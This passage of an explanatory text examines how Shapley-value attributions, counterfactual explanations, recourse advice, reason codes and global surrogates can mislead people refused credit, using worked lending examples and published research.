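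*Explainability is Not a Game*, by the same two researchers, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the rest, it predicts seven for arts students from urban households, four for other arts students, and none for students of humanities or sciences. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one activity. Yet when every possible combination of features is counted equally, her Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for her subject.

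The zero comes from contributions that cancel out. The average prediction is about 1.42, so learning only that she is an honours student lowers it to 1. But if we already know that she studies sciences, the average is 0.5, and learning that she is an honours student raises it to 1. The article then changes only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, from seven and four to three and two. Honours status becomes her most important feature, although the predictions for honours students have not changed.

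The article counts how often this happens across all models with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, except the two whose output never changes. More than 99% gave an irrelevant feature a score other than zero in at least one case, and more than 55% ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 1.9%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that such failures also exist for models with arbitrarily many features, but not how common they are in the models that lenders use. NeurIPS, the conference that had published SHAP, did not accept the paper.

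Much of the dispute is about what it means for a feature to have no influence. The dummy axiom guarantees a Shapley value of zero only for features that add nothing to any coalition. The student's subject is not a dummy, because it matters for students outside the honours programme. Huang and Marques-Silva want a zero whenever the feature could not have mattered for this person. The Shapley values correctly answer the question "why one activity rather than 1.42?", but few students would ask it, and a student who took the zero for her honours status to mean that it was unimportant would be wrong.

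### Replies and repairs

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a continuous model with the same problem, in answer to the possible objection that these examples are artificial, with a handful of features and outputs that jump from one value to another. The paper also quotes researchers who defended SHAP in 2025 by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigour. A method can help scientists find promising patterns across thousands of cases and still mislead one refused applicant. Other researchers suggest having experts in the field check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

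The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the function v. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The honours student then gets 1 for her honours status and 0 for everything else. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of database queries by another group, also suggests using measures derived from the Shapley value to remedy SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

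For Ana, the new scores would be one half for each feature. Neither her income nor her missed payments alone guarantees a refusal, since someone who shares one of them can still get the loan if the other feature is good enough. The new scores don't require a baseline person, which removes the problem in the table above. But Ana would no longer learn how many points she lost because of each feature.

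Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, which approximates the new scores. They measured how well the two rankings of features agreed, where 1 means the top features matched perfectly. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a dataset about iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on American census data, and zero on images of handwritten digits. These results show that the two methods often measure different things, but not which one serves people better. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so there may be an exception outside the sample.

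### An attribution is not advice

The Shapley value for Ana's missed payments is a loss of 15 points relative to David. If she had one missed payment, like David, her score would rise by 11 points to 49. She might expect it to rise by 15 points to 53, which would get her the loan. But the 15 is an average of the 11 points gained by removing one missed payment from Ana's application and the 19 points lost by adding one to David's. Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect of changing a person's own data is just one of the contributions that the formula averages.

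Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. In another of their examples, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower their score, because 2 is the maximum, but they may think a higher x would help even more because their x is above average and its attribution is positive.

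### An attribution is not a fact about the world

Researchers make a related mistake when they treat attributions as findings about customers, patients or borrowers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. Some, for example, claimed that SHAP had revealed what satisfies hotel guests.

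Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data with simple linear relationships, so they knew the true effect of every feature. SHAP and LIME typically failed to match these effects and often got even the sign wrong. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, and it got worse with more features.

SHAP fails because its attributions also depend on how far a person is from the average. In a linear model with independent features, an attribution is the feature's coefficient times that distance. Suppose a score rises by one point per thousand euros of income, and the average income is 40,000 euros. Someone who earns 30,000 gets an attribution of −10 for income, someone who earns 40,000 gets 0, and someone who earns 60,000 gets +20, although an extra thousand euros would raise each person's score by one point. Ragodos and colleagues found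 that dividing SHAP values by the distance from the average brought them closer to the true effects but did not fully solve the problem.

The model may also have learned a false pattern, which an accurate explanation would reproduce. Even a real pattern in the data may not be causal. In the divided city, conditional removal attributes a loss of 5 points to the northerner's district, but moving south would change neither the score nor the person's ability to repay a loan. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions only to suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers should then test by other means.

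## What does a counterfactual explanation tell the person?

Ana can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have got her the loan, which her attributions don't show. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

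The general form is: you got this score because certain features had certain values, and if those features had had other values while everything else stayed the same, you would have got that score instead. Ana's lender could tell her any of the following:

- With an income of 50,000 euros, you would have got the loan.
- With no missed payments, you would have got the loan.
- With one missed payment and an income of 31,250 euros, you would have got the loan.

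All three statements are true. At her present income, one missed payment would still leave her a point short. The lender needs a way to choose between them, and Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change.

### How to measure the smallest change

They write the search as an optimisation problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ana's data, x′ is an altered version of it, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes moving far from Ana's real data. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. A simpler version for yes-or-no decisions finds the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is at least 50.

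Developers train a neural network by adjusting the model's weights while holding the data fixed. This search adjusts the data instead, so the same optimisation software can do both. The lender runs the search on its own model and sends Ana only the result.

The distance measure, like LIME's, has to put euros and missed payments on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one as a first choice:

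d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, over all features k

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, we find the feature's median, measure how far each applicant's value is from it, and take the median of those distances. Changes to a feature that varies a lot between applicants therefore count for less. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that are easier to understand because they alter only a few features.

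For Ana, the result depends on how many euros of income the scale treats as equal to one missed payment. The table gives the distance to each of the three counterfactuals in thousands of euros, with the smallest in bold.

| One missed payment counts as much as | Income of 50,000 euros | No missed payments | One missed payment and 31,250 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 20 | **2** | 2.25 |
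| 10,000 euros | 20 | 20 | **11.25** |
| 20,000 euros | **20** | 40 | 21.25 |

The lender's model is the same in every row. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero and the formula doesn't work, so the lender has to choose another scale.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. An unscaled distance, which squares the changes, gave an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. With the distance above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

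The search can also return values that make no sense. Unless the lender restricts it to whole numbers, Ana could learn that 0.91 missed payments would have been enough. In the law school data, where race was coded as 0 or 1, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. The researchers fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer answer. For both Black students in their published sample, that answer changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the features that affect the prediction.

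### From counterfactual to recourse

The distance measure doesn't account for the time or effort a change takes. Of Ana's three counterfactuals, only the one about income describes something she can still do, unless old missed payments stop counting. If the lender ignores payments missed more than three years ago and one of hers is almost that old, she can wait a few months and ask for a raise of 1,250 euros, which is far easier than finding another 20,000 euros a year.

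To give recourse, the lender therefore has to replace the distance with an estimate of how hard each change would be for the person, and rule out changes that nobody can make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish between features that can't change (such as race), features a person can change directly (such as a bank balance), and features that change only when something else does (such as a credit score). The changes also have to be realistic in combination. For example, if an explanation adds three years of work experience, it also has to add three years to the person's age.

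Recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Someone who thinks it was wrong needs grounds to challenge it, and counterfactuals provide only weak ones, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026).

### A raise also changes savings

The definition of a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but in real life one change often causes others. Karimi and colleagues describe a lender that approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

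Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary. We can work out what a raise would do in three steps:

1. Estimate what is particular to this applicant. A salary of $75,000 predicts savings of $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 more than expected. We assume this extra amount stays the same.
2. Make the change, for example a raise of $10,000.
3. Calculate the consequences. Savings rise to 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, which is $28,000.

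The new total is 85,000 + 5 · 28,000 = 225,000, so the applicant qualifies. A raise of $10,000 is enough, compared with $25,000 in the counterfactual.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If Ana's lender deducted five points from anyone who had been in their job for less than a year, a new job at 50,000 euros would give her a score of 45, and she would be refused again. She would need to earn about 58,300 euros in the new job to be approved.

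Karimi and colleagues therefore argue that a lender should search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model (equations for how the person's circumstances affect one another) to predict the results. They tried this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938, the ordinary method recommended being six years older. The causal method recommended asking for $800 less and applying a year later, which they estimated would take 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice would have taken an average of 39% more effort with one model and 65% more with another. These estimates come from a formula, and nobody asked the applicants which advice they would have preferred.

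Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose, because building an accurate one and explaining it to the public is extremely hard. They also point out that counterfactuals can help people spot wrong data, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others. This is a good reason to leave out causal models when checking data, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants advice. Anyone who turns a counterfactual directly into advice is making a causal assumption, either that the features don't influence each other or that the person can hold the rest fixed without effort.

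### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people easily overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. In fact, someone can raise their income by asking for more pay, working longer hours or changing jobs, and a job change also resets their length of employment.
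- The training data show how different changes compare. One lender's data may treat a year in the same job as equal to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's data may treat it as equal to $10,000. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost a particular applicant.
- The features matter only for this decision. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would pay a high price for following a lender's advice to stay.
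- The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. A model is monotonic if moving a feature further in the recommended direction never hurts. One that prefers people with two to four years in their job to people with five or more is not, so an applicant can overshoot. Real lenders also set interest rates, and the advice may lead to a loan at a rate the applicant would never accept.

A lender could avoid some of these problems by learning about each applicant's health, family and plans, but this would invade their privacy. The lender can also choose whichever true counterfactual benefits it, for example by steering people towards the interest rate that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes to a client.

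### When the model changes

Ana may need a year or more to reach 50,000 euros, and by then the lender may have retrained its model on newer data. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often such advice still works after retraining. They trained a model on an older dataset, generated counterfactuals for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on a newer dataset, and counted how many of the counterfactuals the new model rejected. The table shows some of the results for the method of Wachter and colleagues. The bail data come from 1978 and 1980, and the credit data are the German dataset before and after researchers corrected it.

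| Type of model | Advice that failed, bail data | Advice that failed, credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 98% | 4% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 1% | 37% |
| Boosted trees (many decision trees) | under 1% | 24% |

The linear models did worst on one dataset and best on the other, so lenders can't take a typical failure rate from these figures. Advice failed even when the models were accurate, as with the logistic regressions on the bail data, which were right about 95% of the time. Advice from a causal method also failed on the credit data, in 96% of cases with a random forest but in none with logistic regression.

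Under simplifying assumptions, Rawal and colleagues also prove that advice is more likely to fail when it asks for a smaller change. A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the decision flips, so it leaves no margin. If retraining lowered every score by one point, Ana would need to earn about 51,700 euros instead of 50,000. The lender could protect her by aiming for a score of 55, but it would have to tell her to earn about 58,300 euros.

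Even retraining on the same data can invalidate the advice, because training involves some randomness. Sometimes the advice itself causes the problem. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tells rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub, a site where people share code. Some of them use a tool that posts automatically every day. The next model learns from their data that activity no longer indicates skill, so it rejects applicants who followed the advice.

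König and colleagues simulated this with several artificial datasets and a real one on college grades. In the college example, the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. This happened with both ordinary counterfactuals and causal advice like that of Karimi and colleagues, which predicts the consequences of an action but still aims only to change the model's output. When the advice was limited to actions that made people better qualified, acceptance rates didn't fall in any of the simulations. The researchers had deliberately made signs of ability easier to change than ability itself, so the 80% drop is not a forecast for real colleges. They also built a case in which even advice that improves qualifications stops working.

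There may also be too few places for everyone who improves. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers a setting where applicants compete, and someone who follows the advice can still lose to others who followed theirs or to a strong newcomer. The paper proposes training a system to give recommendations that remain valid for a fixed period.

### Similar people, opposite advice

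Researchers call an explanation method robust if a small change in a person's data never causes a sudden jump in the explanation, so two almost identical applicants get almost identical explanations. This is separate from whether an explanation stays valid after the model is retrained. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models, no method that gives one explanation per person can be robust and also give recourse to everyone who could get a different decision by making a change within reach.

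Suppose a lender offers loans for up to 12 months or for at least 24 months, but nothing in between, and applicants can change the length they ask for by at most eight months. Someone who asks for 13 months has to shorten the loan, and someone who asks for 23 has to lengthen it. Between these two people, the advice must either jump suddenly from "shorten" to "lengthen" or change gradually and pass through "change nothing". "Change nothing" would be wrong for the person who received it, because they could have got a loan by changing the length.

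The proof uses the same idea and covers both counterfactuals and attributions such as those from LIME and SHAP. The conflict doesn't arise if the approved cases form a region without dents or holes and people can change every feature freely, because the nearest counterfactual then changes smoothly from one person to the next. Linear models produce regions of this shape, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise with most of the more complex models in use, including decision trees and neural networks.

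Fokkema and colleagues also give an example inspired by one author's attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their test system rejects pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. A darker background would have fixed one rejected picture, but LIME and SHAP gave nearly the same value to every pixel. Following those values would mean brightening or darkening the whole picture equally, which doesn't change the contrast. If a lender has to choose, they would rather it give up robustness than recourse.

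### Several answers, or a promise

Another solution is to give people more than one counterfactual. The lender in the last example could tell everyone between the two limits that both 12 and 24 months are possible, so similar applicants would get similar explanations. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving several diverse counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points. Ana could get all three of hers and pick the one that suits her life, which she knows better than the lender does. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, mainly to help them challenge decisions. Barocas and colleagues warn that people could reconstruct the model from enough counterfactuals, so lenders are unlikely to give many.

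More answers don't help if the lender changes its model before Ana can act on any of them. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could keep the old model for her next application, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a certain time. The contract would also have to say what must not change, because if Ana reached 50,000 euros but missed another payment, she would need 87,500 under the formula. A time limit makes sense because the lender would have to keep its promise even if a recession had made such loans riskier.

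*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) treats the advice as an agreement and proposes a technical way to honour it. Before retraining, the lender adds every counterfactual it has given to the training data, together with the promised decision. This makes the new model more likely to approve people who followed the advice, but it can't guarantee approval, because a model doesn't reproduce every example it was trained on. The added cases also contain no evidence that such applicants repay their loans, so adding many of them may make the model less accurate.

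## What do a model's parameters or a list of main factors reveal?

A lender can also tell applicants part of the actual rule instead of approximating it. How much they learn depends on the form of the rule, and a points table is the easiest form to read. Take a second invented lender, which approves anyone with at least 50 points:

| Feature | Points | Points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | under 20,000 euros: 10 | 20,000 to 40,000 euros: 18 | over 40,000 euros: 30 |
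| Payment history | three or more missed payments: 5 | one or two: 20 | none: 30 |
| Length of credit history | under 2 years: 2 | 2 to 5 years: 10 | over 5 years: 25 |

Felix earns 28,000 euros, has missed one payment and has a four-year credit history. He gets 18 + 20 + 10 = 48 points, so the lender refuses him. With the table he can check the sum, notice if the lender has put him in the wrong bracket, and see that a clean payment record would have given him 58 points. The points are model parameters and work the same way for everybody, so going from one missed payment to none adds 10 points whatever the person earns.

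### Where the points come from

Credit scorers often get the points from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). Each coefficient is the same for everyone, but its effect on the probability of default depends on the person's starting risk. For example, adding 0.69 to the total doubles the odds, which raises a 10% risk to 18% and a 50% risk to 67%.

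*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how a conventional scorecard gives each bracket of a variable a value called its weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bracket's share among defaulters to its share among everyone else. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of the others are in the lowest income bracket, the value is ln 3, or about 1.1. The regression multiplies this value by a coefficient for income, and the lender can convert the result into whole points. The value doesn't depend on the rest of the person's record, so somebody who uses 85% of their credit limit gets the same value with a clean fifteen-year history as with a two-year history and recent arrears.

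A generalised additive model uses a curve for each feature instead of brackets or a single coefficient. Felix could look up his income on one curve and his payment history on another, and add the two values.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts all these models as broadly interpretable in *Task 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. For regressions and decision trees, it says this depends on the number of inputs. The ICO has also found that some banks and insurers use a black-box "challenger" model to choose or combine features for the readable model that makes the decisions. An applicant may then see a feature's weight without understanding the feature, so the ICO wants organisations to record what each engineered feature represents.

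### What if Ana's lender printed its formula?

Ana's lender uses f = 30 + I − 5M − 0.2·I·M, where I is income in thousands of euros and M is the number of missed payments. If she saw only the first coefficients, she would expect an extra 1,000 euros to add 1 point and another missed payment to subtract 5, instead of the 0.6 and −11 that apply to her. Because of the last term, both effects differ from person to person:

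| Applicant | 1,000 euros more income | One more missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| No income, no missed payments | +1 | −5 |
| Clara: 50,000 euros, no missed payments | +1 | −15 |
| Ana: 30,000 euros, two missed payments | +0.6 | −11 |
| 30,000 euros, six missed payments | −0.2 | −11 |

The printed −5 applies only to people with no income. For people with six missed payments, a higher income lowers the score, although the coefficient for income is positive.

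The lender could also write the same rule differently, by measuring income from 30,000 euros and missed payments from two:

f = 38 + 0.6·(I − 30) − 11·(M − 2) − 0.2·(I − 30)·(M − 2)

This gives every applicant the same score as before, but the printed parameters are now 0.6 and −11. When features interact, the individual coefficients depend partly on how somebody chose to write the formula. Ana needs either the whole formula, including the interaction term, or the effects calculated for her case.

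### Units and overlapping features

Even without interactions, comparing coefficients can mislead. Suppose a rule contains only I − 5M. If the lender writes income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the coefficient for income falls from 1 to 0.001, and missed payments seem to matter 5,000 times as much as income.

A common remedy is to multiply each coefficient by how much the feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 15,000 euros and missed payments by one, income scores 15 and missed payments score 5. But among applicants whose incomes vary by only 3,000 euros, income scores 3, and missed payments, still at 5, become the more important factor. The rule is the same for both groups, so the ranking depends partly on the applicants.

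Overlapping features cause another problem. Imagine that a lender counts missed payments in its own records and again in a credit agency's records, and that the two counts almost always agree. These three rules then give nearly everyone the same score:

- subtract 11 points for each missed payment in the lender's records and ignore the agency's;
- subtract 5.5 points for each missed payment in either set of records;
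- add 4 points for each one in the lender's records and subtract 15 for each one in the agency's.

These rules fit the data almost equally well, so adding a few new customers could move the fitted coefficients from one rule to another. An applicant who saw the third rule might think that missing payments to this lender helps. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would produce the second rule and more stable coefficients. But if income had a weight of 8, it would rank above each count of missed payments, even though missed payments subtract 11 points in total.

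Lenders can avoid this by treating related features as one factor. Sudjianto and Burakov group a person's credit limit, balance and utilization (the share of the limit in use), because the first two determine the third. Grouping makes the factor's weight more meaningful but less specific. A person who learns that "revolving credit" counted against them still doesn't know whether their balance was too high or their limit too low.

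### Why single neural network weights mean so little

A neural network has many more parameters, and no single one has a fixed meaning. For example, one unit in a network might calculate I − 5M and pass on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The next layer then multiplies this by 2. If we change the unit's weights to 10 and −50 and the next layer's weight to 0.2, every applicant gets the same score as before. The weight for income can therefore be 1 or 10 in networks that give identical scores.

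For someone who earns 10,000 euros and has missed three payments, the unit outputs zero, and it would still output zero if they earned an extra 1,000 euros. So whether the weight for income matters depends on the person's other data. In a real network, thousands of such units feed into one another, so the effect of each weight depends on many of the others.

### From points to reason codes

Lenders rarely send the whole points table. In the United States, a refused applicant usually gets a few reason codes, which are phrases such as "length of residence". To choose them from a points table, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with some reference and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls.

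Regulation B, which implements the US law against lending discrimination, doesn't prescribe one method, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives two examples in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval, or with the average among all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these is also acceptable.

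For Felix, the two methods give different answers:

| | Income | Payment history | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felix's points | 18 | 20 | 10 | 48 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 24 | 18 | 67 |
| Felix's shortfall | 7 | 4 | **8** | 19 |
| Average just above the cut-off | 20 | 25 | 7 | 52 |
| Felix's shortfall | 2 | **5** | −3 | 4 |

The applicant's main problem is the length of his credit history if the lender compares him with all applicants, but his payment history if it compares him with people who barely qualified for a loan. The length of his credit history isn't a problem in the second comparison, because he has 3 more points for it than that group does. Both explanations are true, and the lender can choose which to send him.

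Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference group close to the cut-off, because a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. This is a good reason to tell Felix about his payment history. But he cannot undo a missed payment, whereas if nothing else changes, his credit history will pass five years in just over a year and bring him to 63 points. A notice based on the group near the cut-off would leave out this route, which is his easiest way to get a loan. Reason codes identify where an applicant is behind a comparison group, but advice about the future requires the points table or a counterfactual.

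The phrases also give little detail about each factor. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. Under a separate law, applicants receive a list of up to four key factors that lowered the credit score the lender used, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The lender can't send this list in place of its own reasons, because the score may be only one part of its decision.

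A reason can also be too broad to be useful. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of a model that rejects an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender used profession to predict income. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

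### When no factor has its own points

Ana's lender cannot simply subtract points for each factor, because part of her score comes from the combination of income and missed payments. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They group related features into factors, choose an approved applicant as a reference, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for the decision.

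As with any Shapley value, the result depends on the baseline. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of baseline matters, using simulated credit records and a model made of many decision trees. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, then with the most similar people from that group. The main reason for refusal changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same baseline, changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of baseline mattered much more than the model's errors in this simulation.

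Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, the delinquency was the main reason for the refusal. Credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with similar applicants, who had all been late with payments too but used only 27% of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

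The same applicant's credit history went back more than 24 years, yet compared with the random sample its length was the second-largest factor against them. The researchers had designed the simulation so that, among people who use a lot of their credit, a shorter history means lower risk. A notice with two reasons would have included "length of credit history", which almost anyone would read as "too short". Leaving out whether a value was too high or too low is harmless when everybody can guess it, but with a complex model the obvious guess can be wrong.

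Dividing a joint effect among factors can also leave important ones off the list. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together raise a person's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilization would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

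The lender could instead rank each factor by what would happen if only that factor changed. This fails when an applicant has two problems and either alone would trigger a penalty. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either problem. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in both cases. A lender could at least name such factors as a pair, although the usual list of single phrases doesn't allow for pairs.

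### Main parameters and public formulas

European Union rules for online platforms require a different kind of list. Under the platform work directive, the list of main parameters includes how a worker's data or behaviour influences the decisions. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms that recommend content to state the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. Under both laws, a platform can describe factors such as a courier's rating without disclosing its code or coefficients.

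A list of a model's parameters or main factors is a global explanation. It can reveal that a platform considers something it shouldn't, or help workers decide what to pay attention to, but the stated importance of a factor can mislead. Suppose an app scores couriers out of 100, with 50 points for customer rating, 30 for the share of jobs they accept and 20 for being nearby. Rating has the largest weight, but if nearly all ratings lie between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5, it changes most couriers' scores by at most 2 points, while accepting 90% of jobs instead of 40% adds 15. A courier who wanted more work would gain more by accepting more jobs than by improving their rating.

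The French decree of 2017 requires something closer to an individual explanation, because public bodies must apply the parameters and their weighting to the person's situation. For Ana's formula, this could mean listing 30 points for income, −10 for missed payments and −12 for the combination of the two, in addition to the 30 points everyone gets.

Many public formulas are much simpler than a credit model. France's housing tax, now abolished for main homes, took a property's official rental value, subtracted any allowances and multiplied the result by local tax rates. With an invented value of 4,000 euros, an allowance of 600 and a combined rate of 25%, the tax would be 850 euros. A taxpayer could check this with a calculator, but couldn't learn from the formula why the tax used that rental value, who set the rate, or why the neighbours paid less.

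In *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, Pégny (2020) studied the housing tax with a French government task force, as well as a score for allocating donor hearts and a predictive policing system. Explaining the algorithms to lay people became difficult sooner than Pégny had expected, even with very simple examples. Explaining why an algorithm uses certain inputs is separate from explaining how somebody sets their values, and the heart score also contains medical terms that a patient may not know. People can therefore have access to the full formula and still lack the explanation they wanted.

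### Parameters that belong to an imitation

A neural network has no short list of coefficients to disclose, but an organisation can create one with a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box across all cases. LIME does this only for cases similar to one person's. To build a global surrogate, the organisation runs many cases through the black box, records the outputs, and fits a linear model or a small decision tree to them. It then reports the surrogate's parameters.

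Suppose we do this for Ana's lender with four applicants who earn 30,000 or 50,000 euros and have missed no payments or two. The best-fitting linear model is:

g = 38 + 0.8·I − 13·M

| Applicant | Lender's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros, none missed | 60 | 62 |
| 30,000 euros, two missed (Ana) | 38 | 36 |
| 50,000 euros, none missed (Clara) | 80 | 78 |
| 50,000 euros, two missed (Eva) | 50 | 52 |

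The surrogate reproduces all four decisions and accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores. But its parameters, 0.8 and −13, differ from those in the lender's formula and from the effects for Ana. The surrogate predicts that she would reach 50 points with an income of 47,500 euros. At that income, the lender's model would give her 48.5 points, and the lender would refuse her again.

A surrogate can even match every output while using the wrong features. In the divided city from the section on Shapley values, everyone in the north had missed payments and no one in the south had. A surrogate that used only the district would reproduce every score, although the lender's model never uses the district. High fidelity shows that the two models agree on the tested cases, but the surrogate's parameters describe only the surrogate. The ICO therefore wants organisations that use such tools to tell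 the people affected that the tools don't give a full picture of the model.

### Scrambling the weights

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when we destroy what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which explain an image model's output by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. The methods they tested calculate these maps from the network's internals. The researchers replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

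Some maps changed a great deal, including those based on simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Others, including those from a method called Guided Backpropagation, barely changed when the later layers were random, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector does without any training, and they looked convincing because people could recognise the objects.

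Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same fault in a family of related methods. All but one of those they tested ignored the weights in the later layers. The mathematical reason they gave is that the result converges towards a single pattern as these methods pass their calculation back through the layers, so it loses the information about which output it was supposed to explain.

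Other researchers found problems with the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some results came from the choice of pictures. If the object is the only thing in the picture, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising the later layers leaves some of the network's earlier structure intact, so even a good explanation shouldn't change completely. They also showed that meaningless, noisy maps can score well, because random noise differs from almost anything. Hedström and colleagues later proposed versions of the test that average out some of this noise. Researchers can therefore use the test to cast doubt on a method, but not to rank the methods that pass.

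A lender could run a similar check on its reason codes by scrambling the model's weights and generating the codes again. If most applicants got the same reasons as before, the codes would not be describing the model. If the reasons changed, that would be only weak evidence that the codes describe the model accurately, since software that always named the least important factor as the main reason would also give different codes with the new weights.

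## How much does one explanation reveal about the model, and can it be checked?

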